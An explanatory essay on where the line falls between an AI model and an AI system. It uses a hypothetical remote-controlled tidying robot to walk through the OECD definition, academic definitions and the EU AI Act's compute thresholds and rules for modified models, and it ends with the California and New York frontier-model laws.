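# What counts as an AI system for evaluation and regulation

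## The parts of an AI system and the usual definitions

An AI system is a set of parts that work together to take in information, compute something from it and deliver the result to an environment, such as a screen, a bank's loan records or a living-room floor. Its core is at least one AI model, which is a very large set of numbers fixed by training, along with the exact computation that uses them. Other components surround the model, and the people who test, regulate and sell AI systems disagree about which ones count as part of the system.

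The disagreement has practical effects. The European Union's AI Act gives some duties to the supplier of a model and others to the supplier of a system. A test score measures a model running in particular software with particular settings, and it can change considerably when only the software changes. A firm that calls its machine autonomous may mean the machine alone or the machine plus an employee watching over a video link. In each case, someone has chosen which parts to include, often without saying which.

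### A robot whose model runs elsewhere

An imaginary home robot that a company sells for tidying rooms can illustrate most of the parts of an AI system. The robot has wheels, two arms, and cameras that send pictures over the owner's Wi-Fi to a server in a distant data centre. A neural network on the server computes what the arms should do next, and the server sends the result back to the robot.

The *trained parameters*, or *weights*, of that network are the numbers that determine how it turns a picture of a sock into a movement toward the sock. To use them, a computer also needs the *architecture*, which specifies exactly which numbers multiply which inputs and in what order. The parameters and architecture together make up the *AI model*, which in this product runs entirely outside the house.

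*Supporting hardware* covers the processors, memory, sensors and actuators (parts that move something, such as a motor in the wrist) that run the model and connect it to its surroundings. The robot has cameras, motors and a small processor in the living room, and much bigger processors in the data centre. The *harness* is a layer of ordinary software between the model and the motors. It cuts the video into pieces that the model can accept, records what the robot has already picked up, gives the model tools such as a floor plan, and carries out the movements that the model chooses. *Safeguards* restrict what users can get out of the model. The company may have trained the model to refuse some requests, may run a filter that stops the arms near knives, and may reserve certain functions for its own staff.

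The server is a *remote component*: the robot needs it while working and reaches it over a network. If the router fails, the robot stops or falls back on a simple program that its own processor can run. A person can also be a remote component. If the robot gets stuck, an employee elsewhere may control its arms directly, which is *teleoperation*. The employee may instead only tell the robot that the dark heap by the sofa is a sleeping cat and let it steer itself, which is *remote assistance*. An *external control system* is any remote component, machine or person, that decides some or all of what the robot does. This includes the server all day and the teleoperator for the few minutes they control the arms.

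A *training pipeline* of data, code, machines and procedures produces the parameters, usually before the robot reaches the shop. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations that training took, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *configuration* is the full list of parts and settings with which somebody tests or uses the system, including the version of the parameters, whether a filter is switched on, and whether an operator is on call.

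### What the robot can do, could do and may do later

*Usable capability* is what a system can do now, in the configuration its users have. For example, the robot can clear the floor of clothes when its owner asks. It has less usable capability in a house with a bad connection, and it may be able to do more or less after the company loads new parameters onto its server, even though nobody has touched the robot itself. If a teleoperator folds the shirts, folding shirts is a usable capability of the robot and operator together, and is weak evidence of what the model can do.

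*Withheld capability* is what the same parameters can do in a configuration that ordinary users don't have. For example, the robot might chop vegetables well in the company's laboratory, where engineers have switched off the knife filter. One US definition, of a "dual-use foundation model", expressly counted such abilities. The *Glossary* of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, takes the term from a 2023 presidential order. The term covers a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model meets the definition even when its supplier puts safeguards between users and the dangerous abilities.

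That is a sensible choice for an authority worried about weapons because, as NTIA points out, people can remove superficial safeguards from models whose parameters anyone can download. An agency checking whether an advertisement for the robot is honest should instead look at what the buyer gets.

*Planned capability* is what the maker says a system will do after changes not yet made. For example, the company announces that the robot will cook by next winter, once a new model is trained. Nobody can demonstrate a planned capability yet, unlike a withheld one, which an engineer with the right access can demonstrate now. The distinction is less clear when the parameters are ready but nobody has written the harness that would let the robot work an oven. Until somebody writes the harness and tries it, the claim that the robot can cook is a prediction about the parameters, so it seems safer to treat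 the capability as planned.

### The OECD definition and its ancestry

Most official definitions of an AI system derive from a text by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An expert group first developed a common understanding of the term in a paper for the organisation, whose council adopted the OECD's AI principles on 22 May 2019. The definition at that time described an AI system as a "machine-based system" that could, for "human-defined objectives", make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing an environment. Member countries approved a new wording in November 2023, and in March 2024 the OECD (2024) published a memorandum explaining it.

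The OECD's *What is AI?*, a commentary on the change, compares the two versions of the definition. In the new version, objectives may now be "explicit or implicit", and the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The new version also adds content to the list of outputs and ends with a sentence saying that systems vary in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment". The earlier version described systems as designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy. The OECD dropped that phrase because readers might have thought it meant that a single system's autonomy rises and falls over time.

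The robot fits the definition. It has an objective, it infers movements from pictures, and the movements influence a physical environment. But the definition fits equally well if the system is taken to be only the server, the server and the robot, or both plus the employee on call, because it describes what a system does without specifying which machines belong to it. The OECD deliberately left liability aside, so it may have had little reason to specify them.

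Some of the vagueness came in with the borrowing. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, traced the OECD's wording back to a textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in its third edition of 2009. Its central notion is the agent, anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. Russell and Norvig keep two things apart. The agent function is a mathematical description of which action follows each sequence of perceptions. The agent program is a concrete piece of software that carries the function out, and it has to run on something physical. Hence their formula:

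$$\text{agent} = (\text{sensors} + \text{actuators} + \text{computing device}) + \text{program}$$

The bracketed part of the formula is the agent's architecture, which here means a physical platform, not the architecture of a neural network. In the tidying robot's case, the server is the computing device, or most of it, so under the formula it is part of the agent wherever it is located.

The OECD's experts kept only some of this and left out the computing device. According to the OECD's *How artificial intelligence works*, an AI system has three main elements: sensors, "operational logic" and actuators. Operational logic maps sensor inputs to the actuators' actions, so it is the same as the agent function. As Sun and colleagues observe, a self-driving car then consists of a radar, an engine and an abstract mapping between them, with no mention of the chips that do the calculating. The term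 "machine-based" implies a machine but doesn't specify which one. This matters most for a product like the robot, whose computation happens on hardware that the owner has never seen.

The diagram in the 2019 scheme allows sensors and actuators to be human, so a program that computes credit scores and the bank clerk who grants or refuses the loan can together form a system. In teleoperation, a person makes the decisions and motors carry them out. Deciding is the job of the operational logic, and the allowance for human sensors and actuators does not obviously cover a person in that role.

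Other official texts do name hardware. The American order of 2023, since rescinded, defined an AI system as any "data system, software, hardware, application, tools, or utility" that operates at least partly using AI. The European Commission's expert group on AI wrote in 2019 of "software (and possibly also hardware) systems". Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wayne Law Review, 2025), a survey of one hundred definitions, also includes guidelines from Qatar that cover hardware, software or both, and a Peruvian law that refers to an electronic-mechanical system. Taken literally, the Peruvian wording might exclude systems without moving parts, so it would cover the robot's body but could miss the server. The American wording includes the server, but also almost any other equipment that uses AI, so naming hardware is of limited help.

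### Where the model ends

Sun and colleagues give the most usable answer to the narrower question of what belongs to the model. They read more than 80 official, standards and policy documents by hand, and searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that discuss definitions. They screened 896 papers from that search and kept only 37. Across the review, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, with some double counting.

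Sun and colleagues also found that the meaning of "model" had changed between OECD documents. In 2019, a model was an "actionable representation" of the system's environment. For the robot, that would be something like the floor plan of the flat that other software consults before deciding where to drive. By 2024, the model was a "core component" used to make inferences, which for the robot means the network on the server that makes the decisions. Sun and colleagues make a good argument for the later sense. Fine-tuning a language model to be polite makes it a less accurate representation of the text it learned from, yet nobody in the industry thinks it has become less of a model.

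Their test starts from the OECD's 2024 description, from which they take three conditions for counting something as part of the model. It should be a core component that the system needs for inference, its parameters should change during training, and those parameters should usually stay fixed afterwards. After applying these conditions to a list of examples, they reduce them to two. Something belongs to the model if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. The table gives their verdicts for six items, with the robot added as an illustration.

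| Item | In the robot | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The network's numbers on the server | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA adapter | A small add-on trained for one kind of kitchen | Yes, once attached | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | A standing instruction to stay away from the stairs | No | No | No |
| Retrieval database | A searchable list of where things belong | Yes, if built into the system | No | No |
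| Temperature setting | How much chance enters the choice of each output | No | No | No |
| Output filter | A check that blocks movements near knives | Yes | Only if somebody trained it | In some cases |

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), engineers freeze the original parameters and train a small extra set that adjusts their effect, which takes much less compute than retraining the whole network. The extra set is useless without the original parameters, so it counts as part of the model it adjusts. A retrieval database, by contrast, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The harness searches the database and pastes what it finds into the model's input.

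The table omits architecture because architecture is not a set of parameters and so would fail the test. Sun and colleagues add it separately because parameters cannot compute anything without it. They use "architecture" to mean the complete graph of operations for one particular network, since a family name like "transformer" fits thousands of models. Their working definition of a model is therefore trained parameters plus their architecture, and of a system, one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these with any further components. On this view, as under the AI Act, a model alone is never a system. The paper faults the OECD for omitting computing hardware, but its own definition of a system does not name hardware either and only includes it among the further components.

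The paper's text says that a system prompt stored with the product can be a core component of the system, while the table says it cannot. This inconsistency doesn't matter here, because a prompt contains no trained parameters. The inconsistency about output filters matters more. In the table, a trained filter may be part of the model, but in their advice on European law Sun and colleagues treat output filters as parts of the system outside the model. These positions can be reconciled using another of their rules, under which several trained parts form one model when they produce a single inference together and none can do so separately. A trained filter that can judge a movement without the main network would then be a second, smaller model inside the same system. This reading seems better, and it keeps the safeguards separate from the model they guard.

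The same rule settles how to count a mixture-of-experts network, which routes each piece of input to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Weitzel describes such a network as multiple AI systems within a single AI system. Sun and colleagues, more convincingly, count it as one model because nobody designed the experts to run separately.

Companies do not always follow these definitions. OpenAI called its document on GPT-3 a "Model Card" and switched to "System Card" with GPT-4; Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind kept "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro, although the document also describes product-level safety filtering. Firms often sell a bundle of model, system prompt and filters as a model. Sun and colleagues hold that selling the bundle under one name does not change its contents or relieve the seller of a model supplier's duties.

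The test applies only to neural networks, and even there it leaves several questions open. One is whether the tools available to an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal, are part of the system. The mechanism that the robot's model uses to call up the floor plan is clearly inside. But if the model can also order detergent from an online shop, the test does not settle whether the shop is inside too. It also leaves open whether the data behind a retrieval database is part of the system, despite the verdict in the table, and when a changed model becomes a new one. The amount of further training is not a reliable measure of how much a model's behaviour changes. The test can establish whether a change is inside the model or outside it, but not how much the change matters.

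### Why the training pipeline usually stays outside

The usual reason for leaving the training pipeline out of the system is that it is part of the system's history and isn't needed to run it. If the robot's company deleted its training data, sold the machines it used to train the network and lost the training code, the robot could still pick up socks. The server needs only the finished parameters, the architecture and something to run them on.

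A robot that keeps learning is an exception. The OECD notes that firms may continue training a model while it is in use, and that an initial assurance of safety may then no longer hold. If the company retrains the network every night on video from its customers' homes, part of the pipeline keeps running while the product is in use, and a robot tested in March will have a different network by April.

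Sun and colleagues also place training data within the scope of the model, even a finished one, because the data shaped the parameters directly. They place data that the system looks up while running within the scope of the system. Including training data in the model is hard to reconcile with their own test, since training data is not a set of parameters and the working system does not contain it. The claim makes more sense as a rule about where to direct complaints. Suppose the company trained its network on video from inside people's homes without asking them. A complaint about this concerns the model and whoever trained it, even if another firm sells the robot. A complaint about the list of the owner's belongings in the retrieval database concerns the system and whoever operates it.

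The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had a different reason to include parts of the pipeline. Its participants wanted to decide when an AI system should be called open source, and some proposed looking only at the licence on the weights. According to a post on the organisation's forum, *Is the definition of "AI system" by the OECD too broad?*, the debate made no progress until the working groups focused on the AI system. They examined four existing projects (Llama 2, Pythia, BLOOM and OpenCV) and asked what a person would need in order to run, study, modify and share each of them. The weights alone turned out not to be very useful. A draft from that stage listed the training code, supporting libraries and model parameters as necessary, but left open whether the architecture was too. The finished Open Source AI Definition also requires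 information about the training data.

A definition of an AI system can leave out the training pipeline for one purpose and include it for another. Someone who wants to know what a robot will do in the kitchen tomorrow can ignore how its parameters were produced. But without the training code, a developer rebuilding the robot's model for a hospital ward can tune the weights a little but cannot repeat or properly correct the original training.

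### Where the system ends

Weitzel doubts that any general rule can determine where a system ends. Of the definitions in his survey, 48 percent apply to a "system", but none of the laws and policies they come from define that word. He tries the obvious rules in turn, and the robot is a fair test of them.

Physical connection was once enough to identify the parts of a computer system. Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking machine consisted of parts joined by several miles of wire, and anything connected to the wire was part of the machine. A modern laptop runs a word processor and a minesweeper game that have nothing to do with each other, and it is connected to millions of other computers. Its connections also change all day without making it a different system. Applied to the robot, a rule of physical attachment would include the arms but exclude the server that moves them. If a network link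 counts as attachment, the rule would include the internet. Weitzel allows that hardware can mark the boundary of systems that their owners deliberately cut off from the internet, and a robot that carried its own model would come close to that.

Defining the system as everything the product needs in order to function would include too much. Weitzel's counterexample is an app that hires outdoor workers, a use that the AI Act treats as high-risk, and that uses a weather app to estimate how many workers it will need. Under this definition, the weather app would fall under the rules for high-risk AI, though its developers may never have heard of the hiring app. The definition would rightly include the robot's server, but it would also include the owner's router, the telephone company's cables and the power grid, because the robot can't work without them either.

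The boundaries of software are no clearer. A program may be spread over many files, and several programs may share a file. Programs also import libraries, which are code that other people write and maintain. Weitzel gives the example of bleak, a library that lets a program use Bluetooth. One line of code brings in 924 more, and bleak itself imports seven other libraries. The program depends on the library, the library does nothing useful by itself, the programmer has probably never read it, and its owner may have no connection with the project. Some components exist too briefly for anyone to settle whether they are part of the system. Weitzel cites a Google project in which one program prompted a language model to write a second program to solve a mathematical puzzle, then repeatedly tested the result and asked for a better one. The robot's model might likewise write twenty lines of code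 for sorting a bookshelf by colour, run them once and delete them.

A rule of common ownership can draw different system boundaries around identical robots, which is hard to accept. One robot's maker might train its own network and run its own server, while the other's rents both from a supplier. The rule would put the server inside the first system and outside the second, even though the robots behave in exactly the same way in the home.

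Weitzel expects courts to weigh several factors instead: whether the programs are meant to work together, whether they serve other purposes, and whether they have a common owner or controller. The robot and its server are meant to work together, but the same network may also answer questions in a phone app for people who own no robot, and the robot and server may or may not have a common owner. Since Weitzel doesn't say how much weight each factor should get, two judges could apply them in good faith and disagree.

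Weitzel's argument is strong against a general definition but weaker against one made for a single purpose. Courts and engineers routinely work with fuzzy boundaries when they know what the boundary is for. Weitzel recommends that lawmakers specify which connections they care about, and Sun and colleagues propose that suppliers of new models state in their documentation exactly where they consider the model to end. A law against injuries in the home could cover everything that can set the robot's arms in motion, which includes the server, the harness and the teleoperator but not the weather app. A law about filming in the home would cover everywhere the video goes, including the company's storage and anyone who watches the pictures, even an employee who never touches the controls, but it would not cover the motors.

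## The EU AI Act: duties for models, duties for systems

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, a firm that supplies both an AI model and an AI system has the duties of both a model supplier and a system supplier. The Act defines an AI system, but the only kind of model it defines is the general-purpose kind, and Sun and colleagues point out that it does so without first defining a model. Guidelines from the European Commission fill some of the gaps. They rely heavily on the amount of computation used to train a model, which its users never see.

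### Article 3(1), element by element

The definition in Article 3(1) closely follows the OECD's. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) split it into seven elements. An AI system is machine-based, is designed to work with some autonomy, and may adapt after deployment. It has explicit or implicit objectives, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence a physical or virtual environment. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they show how the Commission reads it.

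The Commission uses "machine-based" to mean that developers build AI systems with machines and run them on machines. The machine includes hardware (processors, memory, storage, networking units, input and output interfaces) and software, from the operating system up to the applications. Quantum computers qualify, and so would a biological system that could compute. This definition includes the computing device, which the OECD's experts left out. In the tidying robot's case, the machine includes the distant server and the network card that connects to it.

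However, the guidelines don't set a clear limit on what counts as part of the machine. They include any components that "enable the AI system to function", and Weitzel found that this kind of rule would include too much. The Commission also mentions model training among the things that machines make possible, so the computers that trained the network arguably count too. Like the OECD's wording, Article 3(1) leaves open which machines belong to a particular product.

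The guidelines divide a system's life into a "building" phase before deployment and a "use" phase after it, and an element may be present in only one of them. This matters most for inference, because the Commission reads "infers how to generate outputs" as referring mainly to the building phase, when developers use machine learning or encoded knowledge to produce the system. An e-mail filter infers in this sense because it learned from messages that people had labelled as spam or not spam, even if it has learned nothing since.

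If a programmer wrote a second filter by hand, using exactly the rules the first filter learned, the two would treat every message the same way. The Act would cover only the first. Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, excludes systems that follow only rules written by people to carry out operations automatically. Most definitions leave the training pipeline out of the system, but the pipeline can still affect whether the Act covers that system.

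The Commission does not apply this history test consistently. It also excludes some systems that did learn from data, such as machine-learning models that approximate cloud physics inside a weather simulation, and any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match. It treats many years of use as one sign that a system does only "basic data processing". This is an odd sign, because an old method can affect a loan applicant just as much as a new one.

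The autonomy requirement excludes very little. Recital 12 requires "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", and the Commission reads this as excluding only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A program that needs a person to type every input still meets the requirement if it works out the output by itself. A robot arm that only copies a distant operator's movements would probably fall outside the definition. The tidying robot would still be covered while an employee steers it, because the definition concerns how it was designed, not who controls it at a given moment.

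Adaptiveness is optional under the Act's definition, which says that a system "may" exhibit it. A system's objectives are internal to it, such as answering questions about a set of documents accurately. Its intended purpose is set by the provider and might be to help one department with its paperwork. The purpose has more legal weight. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a system can move into a stricter risk category when someone puts it to a new use, even if its makers designed it for something harmless.

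The definition is very broad, but the Commission expects the Act to impose no requirements on the vast majority of systems that meet it.

### What turns a model into a system

Under Recital 97, models are essential components of AI systems but are not systems on their own. They need further components, and the recital gives a user interface as an example. A downloadable file of parameters is only a model, but adding a chat window is enough to make it part of a system. The guidelines on Article 3(1) exclude the distinction between models and systems from their scope.

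Chapter V of the Act regulates only *general-purpose* AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other firms can build into many different products. The Act attaches no duties to a narrow model as a model, so if the robot's network can only turn pictures into arm movements, the Act regulates it as part of the robot.

The duties for systems depend on risk. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* distinguishes four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and the many remaining systems, which pose minimal risk. The table compares the main duties for models with those for systems.

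| What the firm supplies | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training content | 2 August 2025 |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The same, plus model evaluations, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
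| System that talks to people or generates content | Telling people they are dealing with AI, marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk system listed by use, e.g. recruitment or credit scoring | Compliance, design and monitoring duties in Articles 8 to 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk system in a regulated product, e.g. a medical device or toy | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how duties are divided when several firms are involved. Suppose the robot's maker buys a general-purpose language model so that owners can talk to the robot. If the supplier made the model available to the maker in the EU, the supplier is the model's provider and the maker is the system's provider. If the maker trained the model itself, it has both roles, because selling the robot also places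 the model on the market. The roles are the same whether the model runs in the robot or on a server. Offering a model over a network interface counts as placing it on the market, and so does using it internally for a process that is essential to providing a service to others.

The model's duties can pass from its supplier to the robot's maker without any change to the product. Suppose the supplier is based outside the EU and hands the model over there. The supplier is still the model's provider once the robot reaches the EU market, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded that market. If it has, the robot's maker becomes the provider and has to document training that it did not do and may know little about.

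### The compute thresholds

The Commission wanted a test for "general-purpose" that firms could apply easily, and decided that a list of required capabilities was not feasible. Under the two-part indicator it chose, a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or images or video from text. The threshold is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. According to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the drafts by the law firm Orrick, the consultation paper had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some of its small reference models, which academics and non-profits had trained purely for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover.

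The Commission recognizes that the indicator can be wrong in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets it but is not general-purpose, because it performs only one task. A chess model trained with the same compute does not meet it because it does not generate language. A model below the threshold can still be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it is good at a wide range of tasks.

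Article 51(2) of the Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities counts as one with systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. Because firms allocate computers before a large training run, the Commission expects them to estimate the run's total compute before it starts, so the duty to notify can arise before the model's parameters exist.

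A provider can argue that its model does not deserve the label, for instance by submitting benchmark results. But the Commission does not accept present or planned safeguards as a reason to withhold the label, because the model still poses the risk that they reduce. The label therefore takes into account capabilities that safeguards keep from users as well as those users can access, much like the term "dual-use foundation model" in the 2023 US executive order.

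The compute a provider must count depends on the threshold. Below the systemic-risk class, providers count only compute that directly updates the parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, they count nearly all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a firm generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100. It also counts the training of any existing weights that it merges into the new model. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose behaviour the new model learned to copy (distillation). The distillation exclusion matters because a model trained with little compute can get much of its ability from a parent trained with far more.

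### Two fine-tunes of one model

Firms often modify models that others have trained. The Commission treats these firms as providers only if their changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator. A firm becomes a provider if its modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

The reason for using a fraction lies in how compute adds up. The compute for training is typically proportional to the number of parameters, $N$, multiplied by the amount of data, $D$. Further training of the same model on new data $D'$ gives

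$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} \approx \frac{kND'}{kND} = \frac{D'}{D}$$

The number of parameters cancels, so the rule applies equally to large and small models. Under these assumptions, the rule depends only on whether the modifier trained the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did.

Suppose a general-purpose model is trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. One third of its training compute is 10^25 FLOP. Two other firms modify the model.

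Firm A spends 10^22 FLOP on a fine-tune that greatly changes the model's behaviour, for example by training it to comply with requests it used to refuse. That is one three-thousandth of the original compute, so by the indicator Firm A is not a provider. Firm B spends 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on further training that barely changes the model, perhaps because the new data closely resembles the original training data. That is 40 percent of the original compute, so Firm B becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. It must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the model's risks, although its technical documentation need only describe the modification.

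The Commission justifies the heavier duties by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk. This seems to imply that original providers can foresee the effects of small modifications, which is doubtful for Firm A's fine-tune unless the original provider assumed from the start that somebody would remove the refusals. The one-third figure is only indicative, and the underlying standard is whether a modification brings significant change. Firm B could therefore object that its work brought none, and the Commission could try to treat Firm A as a provider by the same logic. The guidelines provide for case-by-case assessment but do not specify how much evidence of changed behaviour would outweigh the one-third figure.

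The calculation is also imprecise, because the Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30 percent. If both figures in Firm B's case could be off by that much, its true share could be anywhere between about 22 and 74 percent of the original compute, which could put it above or below the threshold.

A modifier that cannot know or estimate the original model's compute instead uses a cutoff of one third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A firm that fine-tunes with 5 × 10^24 FLOP would then become a provider only if it did not know the original figure.

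None of this applies when the original provider modifies the model. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with the large pre-training run and to include everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release. If the original provider had carried out both fine-tunes, it would have had to update its documentation and continue its risk assessment, but neither fine-tune would have created a new model.

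### Compute or behaviour

The case for compute is mostly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), one of several studies by outside experts that the Commission's research service published, lists four advantages. Compute correlates with capability. A developer can estimate it before training and knows it before deployment. Outsiders can check it, and a cloud company could in principle do so without seeing its customer's trade secrets. It also tracks cost, so the burden falls on firms that can afford it. Checking compute is easy only in comparison with the alternatives, though. A regulator can compare two estimates of the compute used in a declared training run, but for undeclared runs it may have to rely on whistleblowers or on monitoring large groups of machines.

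However, training compute is becoming a weaker indicator of a model's ability, for several reasons that Erben and colleagues give. Better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations. Some models improve by computing for longer when they answer a question, which adds nothing to the training total. Others learn from data that another model generated. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using thresholds to pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models for closer attention, rather than to track a fixed level of capability over time.

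Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, from the same series, propose measuring a modification's effect directly. Their preferred method gives the original and the altered model a score in each of four broad areas, such as comprehension and quantitative reasoning, and adds up the differences:

$$d_1(C_o, C_a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |C_{o,i} - C_{a,i}|$$

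If the original model scores 4, 5, 4 and 5 and the altered model scores 4, 5, 3 and 3, the differences add up to a distance of 3. A distance above some limit would be a reason to treat the altered model as new. They prefer adding the differences to taking only the largest, because a series of small changes in the same direction adds up to the same total as one big change, so a firm could not escape the rule by splitting its work into steps.

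Their other method compares the two models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement one would expect from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose each question has four options and both models give the correct one an average probability of 80 percent. The expected agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 0.65. If the models' observed agreement is 0.75, their CAPA is about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

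Either method would probably clear Firm B, but whether it would flag Firm A depends on what the test measures. A model that has stopped refusing requests may have the same capabilities as before, in which case the preferred method would show a distance near zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest adding a profile of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do, but they leave that to future work. This addition seems essential for a regulator worried about misuse.

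Some other changes to a model don't show up in compute at all. Quantisation stores a model's parameters with less numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware, which may damage its abilities, and Pacchiardi and colleagues record no compute for it. They also observe that removing a skill is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can remove far more than it can add. They are open to using compute as a stand-in for behaviour, but want somebody to validate it first. Their protocol would apply one kind of modification at several strengths to several models, such as quantisation to 8, 6 and 4 bits, and measure how much each model's profile changes. A regulator would set a threshold on the strength of the modification only if it predicted the size of the change.

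Defenders of compute can reply that behavioural tests are slower and more burdensome, that results depend on the benchmarks, and that someone must still choose the limit. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede most of this and decline to propose a limit, which they regard as a policy decision. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and has left open the option of using benchmarks later. Researchers have begun to propose candidates. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes scoring generality from tests in four areas, and one report in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* derives a measure of high-impact capabilities from existing benchmarks.

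The reply is more convincing for new models than for modified ones. Before a large training run, there is no model to test, and compute is one of the few things known. After a modification, anyone with access to both versions of the model can compare them. The better objection to testing modified models is the cost of testing thousands of small fine-tunes, most of them harmless. A regulator could reduce this cost by studying the few methods that account for most modifications, as Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend, and asking for tests only where a method has been shown to change behaviour cheaply.

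For high-risk systems, the Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition does not depend on compute. A new harness could therefore require the provider to have the system reassessed, even though the harness adds no training compute and the model inside the system remains legally the same.

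### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, also uses a compute threshold. It applies to "frontier models", which are broadly trained, general models whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the European threshold for presumed systemic risk. The model in the example, at 3 × 10^25, is well below California's threshold. It would still be well below if its own developer added Firm B's training, which would bring the total to 4.2 × 10^25.

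SB 53 counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A developer that trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later adds 10^25 exceeds the law's compute threshold, though the addition is about a tenth of the original. California has no equivalent of the one-third rule, but it reserves the heavier duties for developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

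New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but also required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. That version covered models distilled from a frontier model too, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, whereas the European method of counting compute leaves distillation fairly open as a way to stay below the threshold. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

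An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, provoked a dispute over the word "model". *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024) traces the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model" to another bill, AB 2885, whose drafters had based their definition of artificial intelligence on American and international texts. Those texts all described systems, but SB 1047 applied the definition to models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, argued that the bill therefore covered none of the large models it was meant for, because a bare model is not a machine-based system that influences its environment. He proposed replacing "model" with "system" throughout.

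The change would have moved the duties to different people. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a model's safety before someone builds it into a system. A law about models would in effect stop developers from releasing large ones openly, while a law about systems would allow this and place the burden on whoever uses the model. He admitted that this would not stop a user who meant harm. His literal reading of the definition was sound, but a court would probably have hesitated to conclude that the legislature had regulated nothing. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53 still defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an engineered or machine-based system in much the same words, and uses the compute threshold to specify which models it covers.

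### What applies in late 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate a model even before release. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

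The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

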